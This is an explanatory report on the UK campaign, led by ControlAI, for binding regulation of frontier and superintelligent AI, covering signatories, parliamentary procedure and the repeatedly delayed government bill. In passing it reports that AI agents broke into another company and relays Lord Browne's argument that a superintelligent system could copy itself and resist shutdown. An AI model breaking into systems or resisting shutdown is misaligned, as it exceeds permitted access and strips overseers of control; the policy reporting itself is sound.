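# From pledges to law: what UK parliamentarians' support for regulating superintelligence has produced

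## The pledge, the promised law and how Parliament makes law

The United Kingdom has no law specifically for the most powerful artificial intelligence systems. The Labour Party promised one before winning the general election of July 2024, and more than 100 members of the UK's legislatures have since signed a short statement asking the government to deliver it. ControlAI, a non-profit that Andrea Miotti founded and leads, runs the campaign behind the statement. It says it has briefed more than 150 parliamentarians, and the Prime Minister's office, since November 2024. Its backers include the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*.

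Superintelligence means AI that would far exceed human abilities across most fields. Nobody has built such a system. Campaigners sometimes use the word more broadly to include less capable systems. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), which argues for a ban, equates it with "smarter-than-human AI". A 2026 private member's bill instead defines it by the damage a system could do to UK security, as the law firm Pinsent Masons reported in *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*.

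Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which only a handful of companies make. Developers are still trying to build superintelligence, but a law on frontier AI would apply to existing products as soon as it took effect.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), set up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is the government body that tests frontier models. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that its American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget. That would put AISI's budget near $80 million. Developers voluntarily give AISI access to models before release, as ITPro's *Reports* explained in August 2026, but AISI has no power to compel them. City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy* made the same point a year earlier and noted that three-quarters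 of the public wanted the institute to have statutory powers.

AISI's access to frontier models is voluntary and can stop. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI had resumed testing these models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Trump administration had previously blocked testing bodies outside the US from accessing them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, and AISI had no statutory right of access. Access was still voluntary on 1 December 2026, when the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

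### What the statement asks for

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* is four sentences long and makes three claims. It begins by stating that Nobel laureates, AI researchers and the chief executives of the main AI developers have said that the world should treat reducing the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority". On a strict reading, signatories agree only that these people have said so, though it would be odd to sign without sharing the concern.

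The statement makes a much more direct claim about security, that superintelligent systems "would", not just could, "compromise national and global security". The preceding sentence praises specialised AI, such as systems for science and medicine, for boosting growth, innovation and public services. Signatories can therefore support the campaign without opposing AI in general.

The pledge ends with a request that the UK secure the benefits of AI and reduce its risks by "delivering on its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". Binding regulation means legal duties backed by penalties, unlike the voluntary commitments on which AISI relies.

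The statement does not ask for a ban on developing superintelligence, although ControlAI wants governments to impose one and invites the public to ask their MPs to legislate for it. The LabourList article also goes further than the statement, proposing a bill that would make the pursuit of superintelligence illegal and turn AISI into the regulator. Some signatories may well agree with all of this, but signing the statement does not show that they do.

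The statement warns of superintelligence, which does not exist, but calls for regulation of the most powerful systems, which in practice means today's frontier models and their successors. The usual argument for this is that superintelligence, if it comes, will come out of frontier development, so that development is what should be regulated. The statement does not make this argument, set a threshold for "most powerful", choose a regulator or give a deadline. ControlAI separately offers parliamentarians a full draft bill, which it prepared with parliamentary lawyers and presented to No. 10.

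In its manifesto for the July 2024 election, Labour promised to ensure safe AI by "introducing binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (quoted by LabourList). The new government repeated the commitment that month in the King's Speech, which opens a session of Parliament and sets out the bills ministers plan. Because the campaign holds the government to its own policy, a Labour MP can sign without rebelling, and an opposition member can sign to point out a broken promise. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* still reported no dedicated AI bill in September 2026.

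### The tools, from a question to an act

Parliamentarians who want such a law can act in several ways, most of which have no legal force. The table lists them from least to most commitment.

| Tool | Who can start it | Does it end in a vote? | Can it change the law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written question | An MP or peer | No | No |
| Oral question | An MP or peer | No | No |
| Question for short debate | A peer | Normally no | No |
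| Westminster Hall debate | An MP, or a committee | No | No |
| Amendment to a bill | An MP or peer, once a suitable bill is before Parliament | Sometimes | Yes, if it is still in the bill at Royal Assent |
| Ten minute rule bill | A backbench MP | Only if another MP objects | Only if both Houses later pass the bill |
| Government bill | A minister | Yes, wherever members force one | Yes, at Royal Assent |

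Written questions take the least effort. MPs can table any number of them, but only five a day for answer on a named date, according to UK Parliament's *Parliamentary questions*. UK Parliament's *Written questions and answers* says the wait for an ordinary Commons question is seven days by convention, though no rule enforces this. Peers may table up to six a day and can expect a reply within 14 days. The answer puts the government's position on the public record, and the questioner can ask again later to see whether it has changed.

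Ministers answer oral questions in the chamber, where they can be asked follow-up questions on the same subject. An MP may submit up to two oral questions for a sitting day, but no more than one to any department. Ministers give written answers to any questions not reached during Question Time.

Peers can also ask a question for short debate. These debates take place in the Lords at the end of the day's business or during the dinner break, and end with a government reply, according to UK Parliament's *Questions for Short Debate*. Peers do not normally hold a division (a recorded vote) afterwards, according to *Debates in the House of Lords*.

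The nearest Commons equivalent is a debate in Westminster Hall, a second debating room where MPs raise an issue and a minister responds. MPs apply for debates, and a ballot allocates many of the slots. Committees choose others, including Monday debates on public petitions. UK Parliament's *Westminster Hall debates* explains that these debates produce so little that is binding because the motion is neutral, always that the House "has considered" a matter. MPs cannot amend it or hold a division there, though a challenge to the question could lead to a vote in the main chamber. A sitting needs only three people, including the chair. The Electoral Reform Society's *What is a Westminster Hall debate?* says the debates have no legal power but are useful for establishing where MPs stand and showing political support.

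Amendments are the first tool on the list that can change the law. Any MP or peer can propose one to a bill already before Parliament. A new clause, which adds a whole section, is one kind of amendment. In the Commons, the chair can refuse an amendment that falls outside the bill's scope and must reject one that involves spending the House has not authorised. While there is no AI bill, anyone who wants to regulate frontier AI by amendment has to find another bill on a closely related subject.

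Most successful amendments come from the government, according to *How are bills amended by parliament?*, a guide from the Institute for Government, a think tank. Backbenchers often propose amendments to make a political point or probe the government's reasoning, and many withdraw them without a vote after hearing the minister. At committee stage, when members go through a bill line by line, votes are routine in the Commons but rare in the Lords. Either House can later reverse an amendment that passes, and it has no legal effect until the bill receives Royal Assent and becomes an act. Even when an amendment is defeated or withdrawn, ministers sometimes respond with a compromise of their own.

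A ten minute rule bill lets a backbencher propose a new law. Its main attraction is a ten-minute speech in the Commons chamber after Question Time on a Tuesday or Wednesday, when MPs and journalists are around. One opponent may speak for about as long. The House votes only if somebody objects, and a vote in favour only gives the MP leave to introduce the bill. The Hansard Society, which researches Parliament, explains in *What is a Ten Minute Rule Bill?* that the MP then hands the clerk a "dummy" version, and the text need not be printed until second reading, the first debate on a bill's principle. The Society thinks there is rarely time for these bills to get past introduction.

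Government bills go through the same stages as other bills: second reading, committee, report (a further chance to amend) and third reading, in both Houses. But ministers can give their bills parliamentary time and propose a timetable for each stage in the Commons. They can also authorise the spending a bill requires, and a government with a majority can normally expect to win the votes.

### Who controls the time

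Under Standing Order No. 14 of the Commons, "government business shall have precedence at every sitting", subject to exceptions. The exceptions include days for the opposition parties and 35 days a session for backbench business, some of them in Westminster Hall. Private members' bills, which are bills from MPs or peers who are not ministers, have precedence on thirteen Fridays in each session.

Russell and Gover argued in *Taking Back Control* that even these exceptions leave ministers in charge. MPs can question the weekly announcement of Commons business but cannot change it. Ministers decide when non-government business takes place, and a longer session does not guarantee more of it. The Institute for Government's *Who should control the parliamentary timetable?* found that the government at Westminster has more control over debates and votes than governments in many other legislatures.

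Every private member's bill in the Commons competes for time on thirteen Fridays, a total of 65 hours, as the Hansard Society calculates in *Why are Private Members' Bills debated on a Friday?* (2022). Priority depends largely on a random ballot near the start of the session, in which twenty MPs win a place. The top seven can each claim the first slot on one of the first seven Fridays. From the eighth Friday, the bills that have made most progress go first and second readings come last, according to UK Parliament's *Debating Private Members' Bills in the House of Commons*. A ten minute rule bill, which an MP cannot propose until the ballot bills have been introduced, starts well down the list. Rozenberg wrote in *Assisted dying revived?*, before the ballot of 21 May 2026, that only bills placed high in that ballot would have any chance of becoming law in the session.

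Opponents have easy ways to stop the rest. Only the first bill on a Friday is sure of a debate. Speeches have no time limit, so one or two MPs can talk until time runs out at 2.30pm, as the Hansard Society's *Private Members' Bills* (2019) describes. Supporters can force a decision, but they need at least 100 MPs to vote to end the debate on a day when most are in their constituencies. After 2.30pm the clerk reads out the titles of the remaining bills, and one MP can block a bill that day by calling out an objection. The objection often comes from the government.

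In 2018 a single MP, Sir Christopher Chope, blocked a bill to criminalise upskirting (photographing under someone's clothes without consent). He could not stop the policy, though, because ministers wanted it and brought in their own legislation.

A bill that passes second reading still needs a money resolution if it involves new public spending. Only the government can move one, and a bill to create an AI regulator would probably require one. The Institute for Government's *Private members' bills* counted 2,516 such bills between 2010 and 2024, of which 110 became law. Only five of the 110 began under the ten minute rule. Some of the successful bills were in effect government bills, minor measures that departments drafted and handed to backbenchers who had done well in the ballot.

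Most unfinished business lapses when a parliamentary session ends. A session usually lasts about a year, and the King ends it by proroguing Parliament on ministers' advice, so the government decides the date. Motions and unanswered questions fall, according to UK Parliament's *Prorogation*. The assisted dying bill, a private member's bill, was lost this way after more than 100 hours of debate and scrutiny. Peers proposed so many amendments that it ran out of time in the Lords in April 2026, as Dods Political Intelligence's *Is There a Future for the Assisted Dying Bill?* recounts.

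A government bill that began in the Commons can carry over into the next session instead of falling, but only once and only if MPs vote for it. It then resumes at the stage it had reached. The Institute for Government's *What happens to legislation when Parliament is prorogued?* sets out these rules, and the UK government's *Carrying over Bills* (2024) describes the same procedure. Backbenchers cannot carry over their bills in the Commons and must introduce them again from the beginning. No public bill survives a general election, and since a parliament can last at most five years, the one elected in July 2024 has until the summer of 2029 to pass the law that Labour promised.

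## Who signed, and what the signatures commit them to

ControlAI had no contacts at Westminster when it began approaching parliamentarians in late 2024. By early November 2025 it had 85 signatories. Less than a week later, ControlAI (2025) announced that Lord Goldsmith had become the 90th. The total passed 100 in December, according to CARE's *Parliamentarians call for AI regulation* (2025). The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which leads on AI policy, responded that AI was "already regulated in the UK" and that its position had not changed, as quoted in California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*.

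The most exact figure is 125 signatories on 5 May 2026, with 93 at Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. It comes from an assessment of the campaign that lgonza and a co-author posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. Both disclose that they belong to Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped to found. They also took much of their data from ControlAI. Readers can easily check the headcount because ControlAI publishes the names, but they have to take the figures for meetings and conversion rates on trust.

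By late July the reported number of signatories had barely grown. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP and signatory, wrote of "over 125 parliamentarians" in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, and Ahmed (2026) gave the same number in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*. The campaign had gained about eight names a month up to November 2025, about six a month over the next half-year, and then almost none that anyone reported. This is odd, because in July OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. But "over 125" is a loose figure and may have been out of date.

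### Who is on the list

ControlAI's website listed 120 different people in mid-May 2026. Of these, 32 were from the devolved legislatures, the same number as in the assessment, and 88 were from Westminster, five fewer than the assessment's 93. ControlAI asks supporters whether it can show their name and face, so the missing five may have declined.

| Legislature | Named signatories | Members | Share |
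|---|---|---|---|
| House of Commons | 44 | 650 | 6.8% |
| House of Lords | 44 | roughly 750 to 850 | 5% to 6% |
| Scottish Parliament | 16 | 129 | 12.4% |
| Senedd (Wales) | 9 | 60 before the May 2026 election | 15% |
| Northern Ireland Assembly | 7 | 90 | 7.8% |

The Lords has no fixed size, so the share of its members who signed can only be given as a range. If the five unnamed signatories were all MPs, the share of MPs who signed would rise to 7.5%.

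The assessment gives a higher overall figure, about 8.9% of all parliamentarians, which looks like a mistake that slightly overstates the campaign's support. 125 people are 8.9% of about 1,400, which is roughly the Commons and the Lords combined, but 32 of the 125 sit in neither House. Leaving them out gives 93 out of 1,400, or 6.6%. Keeping them in means adding the 279 seats in the devolved legislatures to the total, which gives 7.4%.

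ControlAI's support is cross-party, as it says, but uneven. By the party for which they won their seats in July 2024, the 44 MPs include 25 from Labour, five from the SNP, four each from Plaid Cymru and the Greens, three Conservatives, and one each from the Liberal Democrats, Alliance and the SDLP. Every Plaid Cymru and Green MP elected that year signed, compared with only about one in 16 Labour MPs and one in 40 Conservatives. No Reform UK MP is on the list. Conservative support is mostly in the Lords, where at least a dozen of the party's peers have signed.

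Not signing is weak evidence of opposition. Wera Hobhouse is the only Liberal Democrat MP listed. Yet according to Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*, her party's leader, Ed Davey, planned to use his September 2026 conference speech to call for a global treaty pausing superintelligent AI and an international safety agency modelled on the nuclear one. This goes further than anything in the campaign statement.

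The signatories include many former ministers. Viscount Camrose (Jonathan Berry) was AI minister in the last Conservative government, Lord Browne of Ladyton was defence secretary under Labour, and Lord Goldsmith was a Conservative environment minister. John Whittingdale is a former culture secretary. Anneliese Dodds and Lord Hunt of Kings Heath were ministers under Keir Starmer after the 2024 election, and are now asking the government they served in to keep its promise.

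Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, is not on the list. UK ministers have to support government policy in public, so his absence is weak evidence of his private views. This rule does not stop ministers in Northern Ireland's government from pressing the UK government. Naomi Long, the Alliance Party leader, signed while she was Northern Ireland's justice minister.

Devolved members can question their own ministers, propose motions and lobby party colleagues in London, but they cannot vote on a UK bill. They also could not pass this law themselves, because Westminster keeps control of national security. If a UK bill also affected devolved services such as health, UK ministers would by convention ask the devolved legislatures for consent, although Westminster can legislate without it.

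Some of the 32 may no longer hold a seat. Scotland and Wales voted for new parliaments on 7 May 2026, two days after the count of 125. Twenty-five of the devolved signatories were members of the outgoing parliaments, and ControlAI's website still listed them under their old titles nine days after the election.

### How ControlAI got the signatures

ControlAI describes its method as a funnel with five steps: cold outreach, a briefing, a request to sign, a public statement and finally action in Parliament. About three full-time staff did this work in the UK. By May 2026 they had held more than 160 meetings, including one with the Prime Minister's office.

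About 48.5% of the politicians who were not already supporters signed after a meeting, according to lgonza. The rate excludes anyone who signed by email or agreed before the meeting started. If all 160 meetings had been with different, uncommitted politicians, that rate would have produced about 78 of the 125 signatures, and the other 47 would have come by other routes. Meetings probably won over fewer than 78 politicians, since some must have been with existing supporters or people who were not in a position to sign.

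Half is a high success rate for a small organisation with an alarming message, but a typical MP would probably be less likely to sign if asked. Politicians who agree to a briefing on extinction risk from AI are presumably more open to the subject than those who ignore the email, and there is no published figure for how many ignored it.

Constituents played a smaller part. ControlAI's mailing list has more than 200,000 subscribers. About a quarter are in the UK, and they sent politicians more than 10,000 emails. The assessment attributes only five to ten signatures to these emails. Most of the emails were sent in the second half of 2025, when the briefings were already well under way. Most signatories therefore seem to have signed because an adviser persuaded them or because they already agreed, and few because voters pushed them. MPs who sign without pressure from voters may be more sincere,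 but they will also find it easier to drop the issue.

Press reports have sometimes overstated what the signatories agreed to. Ahmed described more than 125 lawmakers as wanting the government to formally recognise superintelligence as a security threat. City AM said the same campaign urged Starmer to resist American pressure against strict rules. Individual supporters have argued for both, but neither demand is in the text they signed.

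### The letter asking for a ban

On 11 September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers made a much stronger request when they wrote to Andy Burnham. They asked him to support Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence, introduced three days earlier, and to use the UK's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. They wanted the government to build "a coalition of the willing" against what they called a national and international security threat. Stan (2026), in *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*, reported that the signatories included 15 former ministers and that Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and SNP politicians had signed. The government said it did not support the bill.

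This letter is the best available guide to how many backers of regulation also want prohibition. Only MPs and peers signed it, so it should be compared with the 93 Westminster signatories. Stan names five people who signed the letter, four of whom were on ControlAI's list in May: John McDonnell, Lord Goldsmith, Baroness Foster and Lord Butler of Brockwell, a former head of the civil service. The fifth, the broadcaster Floella Benjamin, was not.

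Four out of five is a poor basis for estimating the overlap, because reporters pick out famous names. The overlap is probably large, since ControlAI published the letter and its existing supporters were the obvious people to approach. But even if almost everyone who signed the letter had already signed the statement, they would make up only about three-quarters to four-fifths of the 93. At least a dozen Westminster signatories therefore asked for regulation without signing a call for a ban. Some may oppose a ban, while others may have been away, left Parliament or not been asked.

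Several signatories in the overlap wanted a ban long before September, so not everyone in it moved from supporting regulation to supporting prohibition. Lord Browne signed an international call for a ban in 2025, as did the Labour politician who wrote the LabourList article that December. Lord Hunt called for a moratorium in a February 2026 article. The bill gave people like them something specific to support. The letter therefore shows how many would publicly ask for a ban, but it is much weaker evidence of how many changed their minds.

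Burnham has since taken up the G20 part of the request, but not the ban. He told MPs on 30 November that controlling AI would be the main goal of the UK's presidency, and that he wanted leaders to sign a "Manchester compact" at their summit in November 2027, the Associated Press reported. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists the four safeguards he proposed. Humans would stay in control of AI systems and be able to intervene, developers would have to disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts would assess how well companies manage those risks, and the public would share in the benefits. A company could meet all four while trying to build superintelligence.

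### From testing to prohibition

Viscount Camrose takes one of the campaign's more cautious positions. He wants binding global rules with "tripwires" for very powerful models, which would require developers to test the models and fit them with off switches. He has also called for retraining mechanisms and independent oversight, according to TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls*. Companies that met these conditions could continue to build more capable systems.

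Baroness Berger, who has taken a leading role in the campaign, wants the government to formally recognise superintelligence as a security threat and put guardrails in place. She also wants "serious and significant investment" in British AI, because she thinks the UK depends completely on American and Chinese models. Her ultimate goal is global regulation, which she told Ahmed would be difficult but was urgent.

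Darren Jones, a former Cabinet minister, is not on ControlAI's list, but his position is close to that of the more moderate signatories. In September 2026, after two Anthropic researchers publicly warned that AI could kill everyone, he wrote an open letter to Burnham, the UN Secretary-General and the head of the OECD. He asked for a treaty on "the regulated and safe development of superintelligence" and said he did not mean "a ban on innovation or scientific endeavour", as quoted in AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. His treaty would govern how companies build superintelligence, whereas Sobel's supporters want one that stops it from being built.

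Later that month Jones made a more practical proposal, urging the government to sign a Finnish-led declaration calling for human control of AI and mandatory testing of frontier models before release. More than 20 countries supported the declaration, including Germany, Canada and Ireland, but not the United States or China. Nation.Cymru quoted him as saying that ministers might hesitate because the AI Security Institute has special access to American models, so the government will want to stay close to the US. He thought the UK could sign anyway and offer to broker terms with the Americans. Testing before release already happens voluntarily, so making it compulsory is about the smallest change that would count as binding regulation.

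In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Hunt goes much further, supporting a halt to work on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can proceed safely and the public strongly supports it. He cites Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2026 that he would favour a pause if other companies and countries joined. Hunt takes this as a reason for governments to act, since there is no sign that companies can arrange a pause among themselves.

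Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, makes the fullest case for a ban in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026), a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI. He compares superintelligence with nuclear weapons. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that this was extraordinarily unlikely and went ahead. Browne says AI scientists today are reporting the opposite result, because they know of no way to control systems more intelligent than people. He adds that a nuclear weapon remains a tool, whereas a superintelligent system could improve itself, copy itself and resist being shut down.

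The comparison with 1945 is weaker than Browne suggests. The physicists had a specific calculation to do, and nobody has an equivalent one for superintelligence. The experts he cites are judging systems that do not exist. Their judgement may well be good, and uncertainty about extinction is not reassuring, but a judgement is a different kind of evidence from a calculation.

Much of the disagreement among the campaign's backers is about whether people could control a superintelligent system. If they could, Camrose's tests and off switches might be enough. But if Browne is right that such a system would resist being shut down, an off switch would fail just when it was needed, and the only safe time to intervene would be before anyone built the system. People on both sides can sign the campaign statement because it doesn't address this question.

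It is also unclear how much Britain could achieve alone. Browne wants the UK to ban superintelligence at home and then build a coalition of states to ban it everywhere. He admits that the danger could come from a developer outside the UK, whom a domestic ban would not cover. Sobel accepts in PoliticsHome that his bill may not bring about an international agreement by itself, but he thinks it would force the government to confront the threat. Browne is optimistic about the diplomacy because he believes no state has an interest in a technology that nobody can control. Hunt, however, writes that major military powers have a clear incentive to seek a decisive advantage through superintelligence, although racing for it would put their own security at risk.

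The LabourList author treats a ban as a way of keeping the manifesto promise. "Binding regulation" could be read as including a ban, but Labour did not promise one. In the manifesto, Labour wrote of ensuring the safe development of powerful models, which implies that companies would keep developing them.

### What a signature is worth in Parliament

In an assessment, lgonza rates signing the statement as a high-commitment request, well above joining a parliamentary group. That rating seems fair for a Conservative such as Camrose, who was AI minister in a government that chose not to legislate, but it is less convincing for a Labour backbencher, who can sign without rebelling. Both have gone on record about extinction risk, and constituents and journalists can hold them to it. A few years ago, it would have been unusual for any politician to do this.

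No signatory has promised to vote for any particular bill, or to attend the vote. This matters most on Fridays in the Commons, when ending debate on a private member's bill takes the votes of 100 MPs. If all 44 listed MPs voted together, they would still be 56 short. They might also disagree, since the statement doesn't specify which companies a law should cover or what it should require. A signatory could reject Sobel's bill as too drastic, or a government bill as too weak, without contradicting the statement.

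Signing is the third of five steps in ControlAI's funnel, followed by public statements and parliamentary action. Lord Browne reached the fourth step when he wrote publicly in favour of a ban, but he was retiring from the Lords at the time, so he will have no vote on any bill that follows.

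## The government's promised frontier AI bill and its delays

In one sentence of its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models and a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes. The government has acted on the deepfake ban. Narayan (2026) said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that he was proud to be the minister who banned the use of AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent. Ministers have not published even a draft bill to regulate the developers, and the date when they or their colleagues expected one has changed repeatedly.

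| Date | Who was in charge | When the bill was due | Who said so |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Peter Kyle, science secretary | No date | The King's Speech |
| November 2024 | Peter Kyle | During 2025 | Kyle, in public |
| February 2025 | Peter Kyle | Summer 2025 at the earliest | Unnamed Labour sources |
| June 2025 | Peter Kyle | The session starting around May 2026 | Unnamed sources |
| March 2026 | Liz Kendall, science secretary | 2027 | Press reports |
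| May 2026 | Keir Starmer's government | No AI bill in the programme | The King's Speech |
| November 2026 | Andy Burnham, with Kanishka Narayan as AI minister | After international principles, no date | Burnham, to a committee of MPs |

### The short bill of 2024

On 17 July 2024 the King told Parliament that his government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. This wording was softer than the manifesto's. None of the roughly 40 bills that ministers listed alongside the speech was an AI bill, so Kyle, who ran DSIT, had no place in the programme for the promised legislation.

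He described the bill publicly at a Financial Times conference that November. He said the voluntary testing agreements with AI companies were working and that the law would make them binding. It would also turn AISI into an arm's-length body, which ministers would fund but not run from inside a department. He expected to legislate within the next year.

Most of the other details come from Labour sources who spoke anonymously to the Guardian in February 2025. They said ministers had planned a short bill within months of taking office and had hoped to publish it before Christmas. The bill would have required companies to hand over large models, such as those behind ChatGPT, for AISI to test. It was meant to address the fear that AI could become advanced enough to endanger humanity, which is also the fear behind ControlAI's statement.

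A legal duty on companies to hand over models would have given AISI a claim to access when the Trump administration cut it off. A British statute might not have been enough, since an American company cannot easily comply with British law if the US government forbids it. But ministers could have made testing a condition of offering a model in the UK, so that a company refusing access would have risked losing the UK market.

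Several important details of the bill never became public, including which models counted as large, whether testing had to come before release, what penalty a company would face for refusing, and whether AISI could block a model that failed. The Guardian's sources disagreed about how far the work had got. One said that a version had been ready for months, while another said that there were still no hard proposals, so it is unclear whether ministers ever had a finished bill to shelve.

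The campaign's more cautious backers, such as Viscount Camrose, who wants tests and off switches, now ask for something close to this bill. Alex Sobel's private member's bill goes much further. It would ban superintelligence and, according to Mondaq, let the government monitor and restrict its "precursors". Sobel's bill assumes that the state will at some point have to stop companies from building more capable models, whereas Kyle's approach assumed that they would continue and that the state would inspect each model.

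Either bill would satisfy the wording of the campaign statement. If ministers had passed the short bill in 2025, they could fairly have said they had kept the manifesto promise, but most of the roughly 70 MPs and peers who later asked Burnham for a ban would presumably still have wanted one.

### A bigger bill, then no bill

By February 2025 the Guardian's sources did not expect the bill before the summer. The government said publicly that it remained committed to legislation and would consult in due course. In June the Guardian reported that Kyle now wanted a "comprehensive" bill covering both AI safety and copyright, and that it would not be ready before the next King's Speech, a delay of at least a year.

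Copyright had become the government's most difficult AI problem. In December 2024 ministers had proposed letting developers train models on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out. Musicians, writers and publishers objected strongly. In the House of Lords, Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer and film director, led attempts to make AI companies disclose which works they had used. Peers attached these demands to the Data (Use and Access) Bill, a government bill that did not regulate frontier models. Copyright then dominated the bill's "ping-pong" stage, when the two Houses send a bill back and forth until they agree on a text.

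A government source told the Guardian that the AI bill could provide a solution. Kyle also planned a working group of parliamentarians. The chairs of three Commons committees wrote to him jointly about it, and the Liaison Committee (2025) published their letter on 10 June.

Combining frontier AI and copyright in one bill made it harder to pass. A duty to submit models for testing would affect a handful of companies, most of which already allowed testing voluntarily, but copyright set two large industries against each other. The combined bill could move only as fast as its copyright provisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act, which received Royal Assent on 19 June 2025, gave ministers nine months to publish a report on AI and copyright. They were unlikely to introduce a comprehensive bill before that report, so the merger alone delayed frontier regulation into the spring of 2026.

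Kyle left DSIT in the September 2025 reshuffle. Liz Kendall replaced him as science secretary and Narayan became AI minister. The consultation that observers expected late that year did not appear. In October 2025 Kendall opened a call for evidence on a separate proposal, the AI Growth Lab, which would help companies test AI products under relaxed rules. In March 2026 the press reported that the AI bill had been delayed to 2027.

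The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 left out the bill, confirming that it was not coming soon. Ministers can still introduce a bill omitted from the speech, but they had given other bills priority for parliamentary time. A week later, a senior Labour MP asked in the Commons whether the UK should review its voluntary approach. According to Westminster Brief, the minister talked about enforcing existing law and mentioned "ongoing conversations on further policy".

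The government did bring forward the Regulating for Growth Bill, which provides for regulatory sandboxes. A sandbox is a supervised trial in which a regulator relaxes or suspends particular rules for a limited time so that a company can test a product in real conditions. In its plans for the AI Growth Lab, DSIT had suggested healthcare, professional services, transport and manufacturing as early candidates. For example, a supplier might test an AI tool that current rules would bar from hospital wards. The regulator would monitor the trial and could end it.

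Sandboxes remove obstacles for companies that want to use AI in regulated sectors, while the promised bill would have placed new duties on the companies that build the most powerful models. Sandboxes can be useful, and a government could run them while also regulating frontier developers. But a developer could release a new frontier model without entering a sandbox, and AISI would have no more right to test it than before.

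### Why the bill slipped under Starmer

Ministers never fully explained the delays in public. The best way to judge each proposed cause is to check whether it fits the dates and whether any named source has cited it.

**Alignment with the United States** fits the first delay best. Donald Trump won the presidency in November 2024, just before the short bill was due. In February 2025 the Guardian's sources said his victory had led to a rethink, and one said the bill's future was uncertain because of him. That same month Britain joined the US in declining to sign an international declaration on AI at a summit in Paris. The British government said it declined because the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security. In September 2025 the two countries signed a technology deal during Trump's state visit, and American companies promised to invest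 about £31 billion.

No minister has said on the record that Washington stopped the bill. The closest named testimony comes from Darren Jones, who said after leaving the Cabinet that AISI's access to American models might make ministers hesitate over the Finnish-led declaration. The same worry would apply to a law imposing duties on American companies. But the fear of losing access is a strange argument against a law designed to guarantee it, unless ministers believed that American companies would rather leave the UK market than comply.

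The government was open about wanting growth. In January 2025 it adopted an action plan for expanding the AI industry, and Starmer said the UK would test and understand AI before regulating it. Unnamed sources told the Guardian that ministers feared a law would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. Smith (2026) supports that fear in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, arguing that Britain depends on quick access to American and Chinese models because it has no general-purpose frontier developer of its own. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU.

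Those figures support the argument only weakly. The UK had no frontier AI law, so other rules or commercial choices must explain its 7%. The EU does have an AI law, and its figure is only four percentage points higher. Even if that law caused the whole gap, it would account for only a few late or missing releases in every hundred. Ministers might still consider that too many when models are improving quickly, especially if the missing models are the best for cyber defence.

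Copyright explains only the second delay, because the short bill was separate from the copyright proposals and had already missed Christmas 2024 when Kyle decided to merge the two. Much of the evidence for the merger also comes from anonymous sources, but it is fairly good because the dispute in Parliament was public and the committee chairs wrote to Kyle about his working group.

There is less direct evidence of company lobbying. AI companies had plenty of access to ministers, but meetings alone do not show what the companies asked for or whether they got it. Ministers who worried about Britain's attractiveness to investors may have taken that view from companies or reached it on their own.

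Changes of minister probably caused some delay in the autumn of 2025, when Kendall inherited the unfinished plan and the consultation failed to appear. But Kyle was in charge during the first two delays. Narayan has been AI minister since September 2025 and kept the job under Burnham, so the government has had someone who knew the subject throughout that time.

### Narayan's case against a bill

Burnham became Prime Minister in July 2026. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quoted a Financial Times assessment that AI then seemed "largely peripheral" to him. He reorganised the departments, and DSIT no longer exists. He also gave Narayan a seat at the Cabinet table. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reported that he later told MPs he "had to be persuaded" to do so.

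The new government began to defend not having a bill instead of promising one later. At Labour's conference in the autumn, Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". According to Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Narayan claimed that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacks the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

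John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was overstating the law. Developers can lawfully train a model on material they own or have licensed. If they use other people's work without permission, the owners can sue them, but it is unlikely to be a crime. Buyers thought Narayan was really describing how difficult and expensive it would be to license enough data.

Getty Images' case against Stability AI exposes a larger gap. Getty, a picture agency, claimed that Stability had copied its images to train an image generator, but dropped that part of its case because there was no evidence that the training had happened in the UK. A developer can therefore train a model abroad, beyond the reach of the rule that Narayan relied on, and then offer it to British users. Kyle's bill was meant to test the leading frontier models, which come from abroad.

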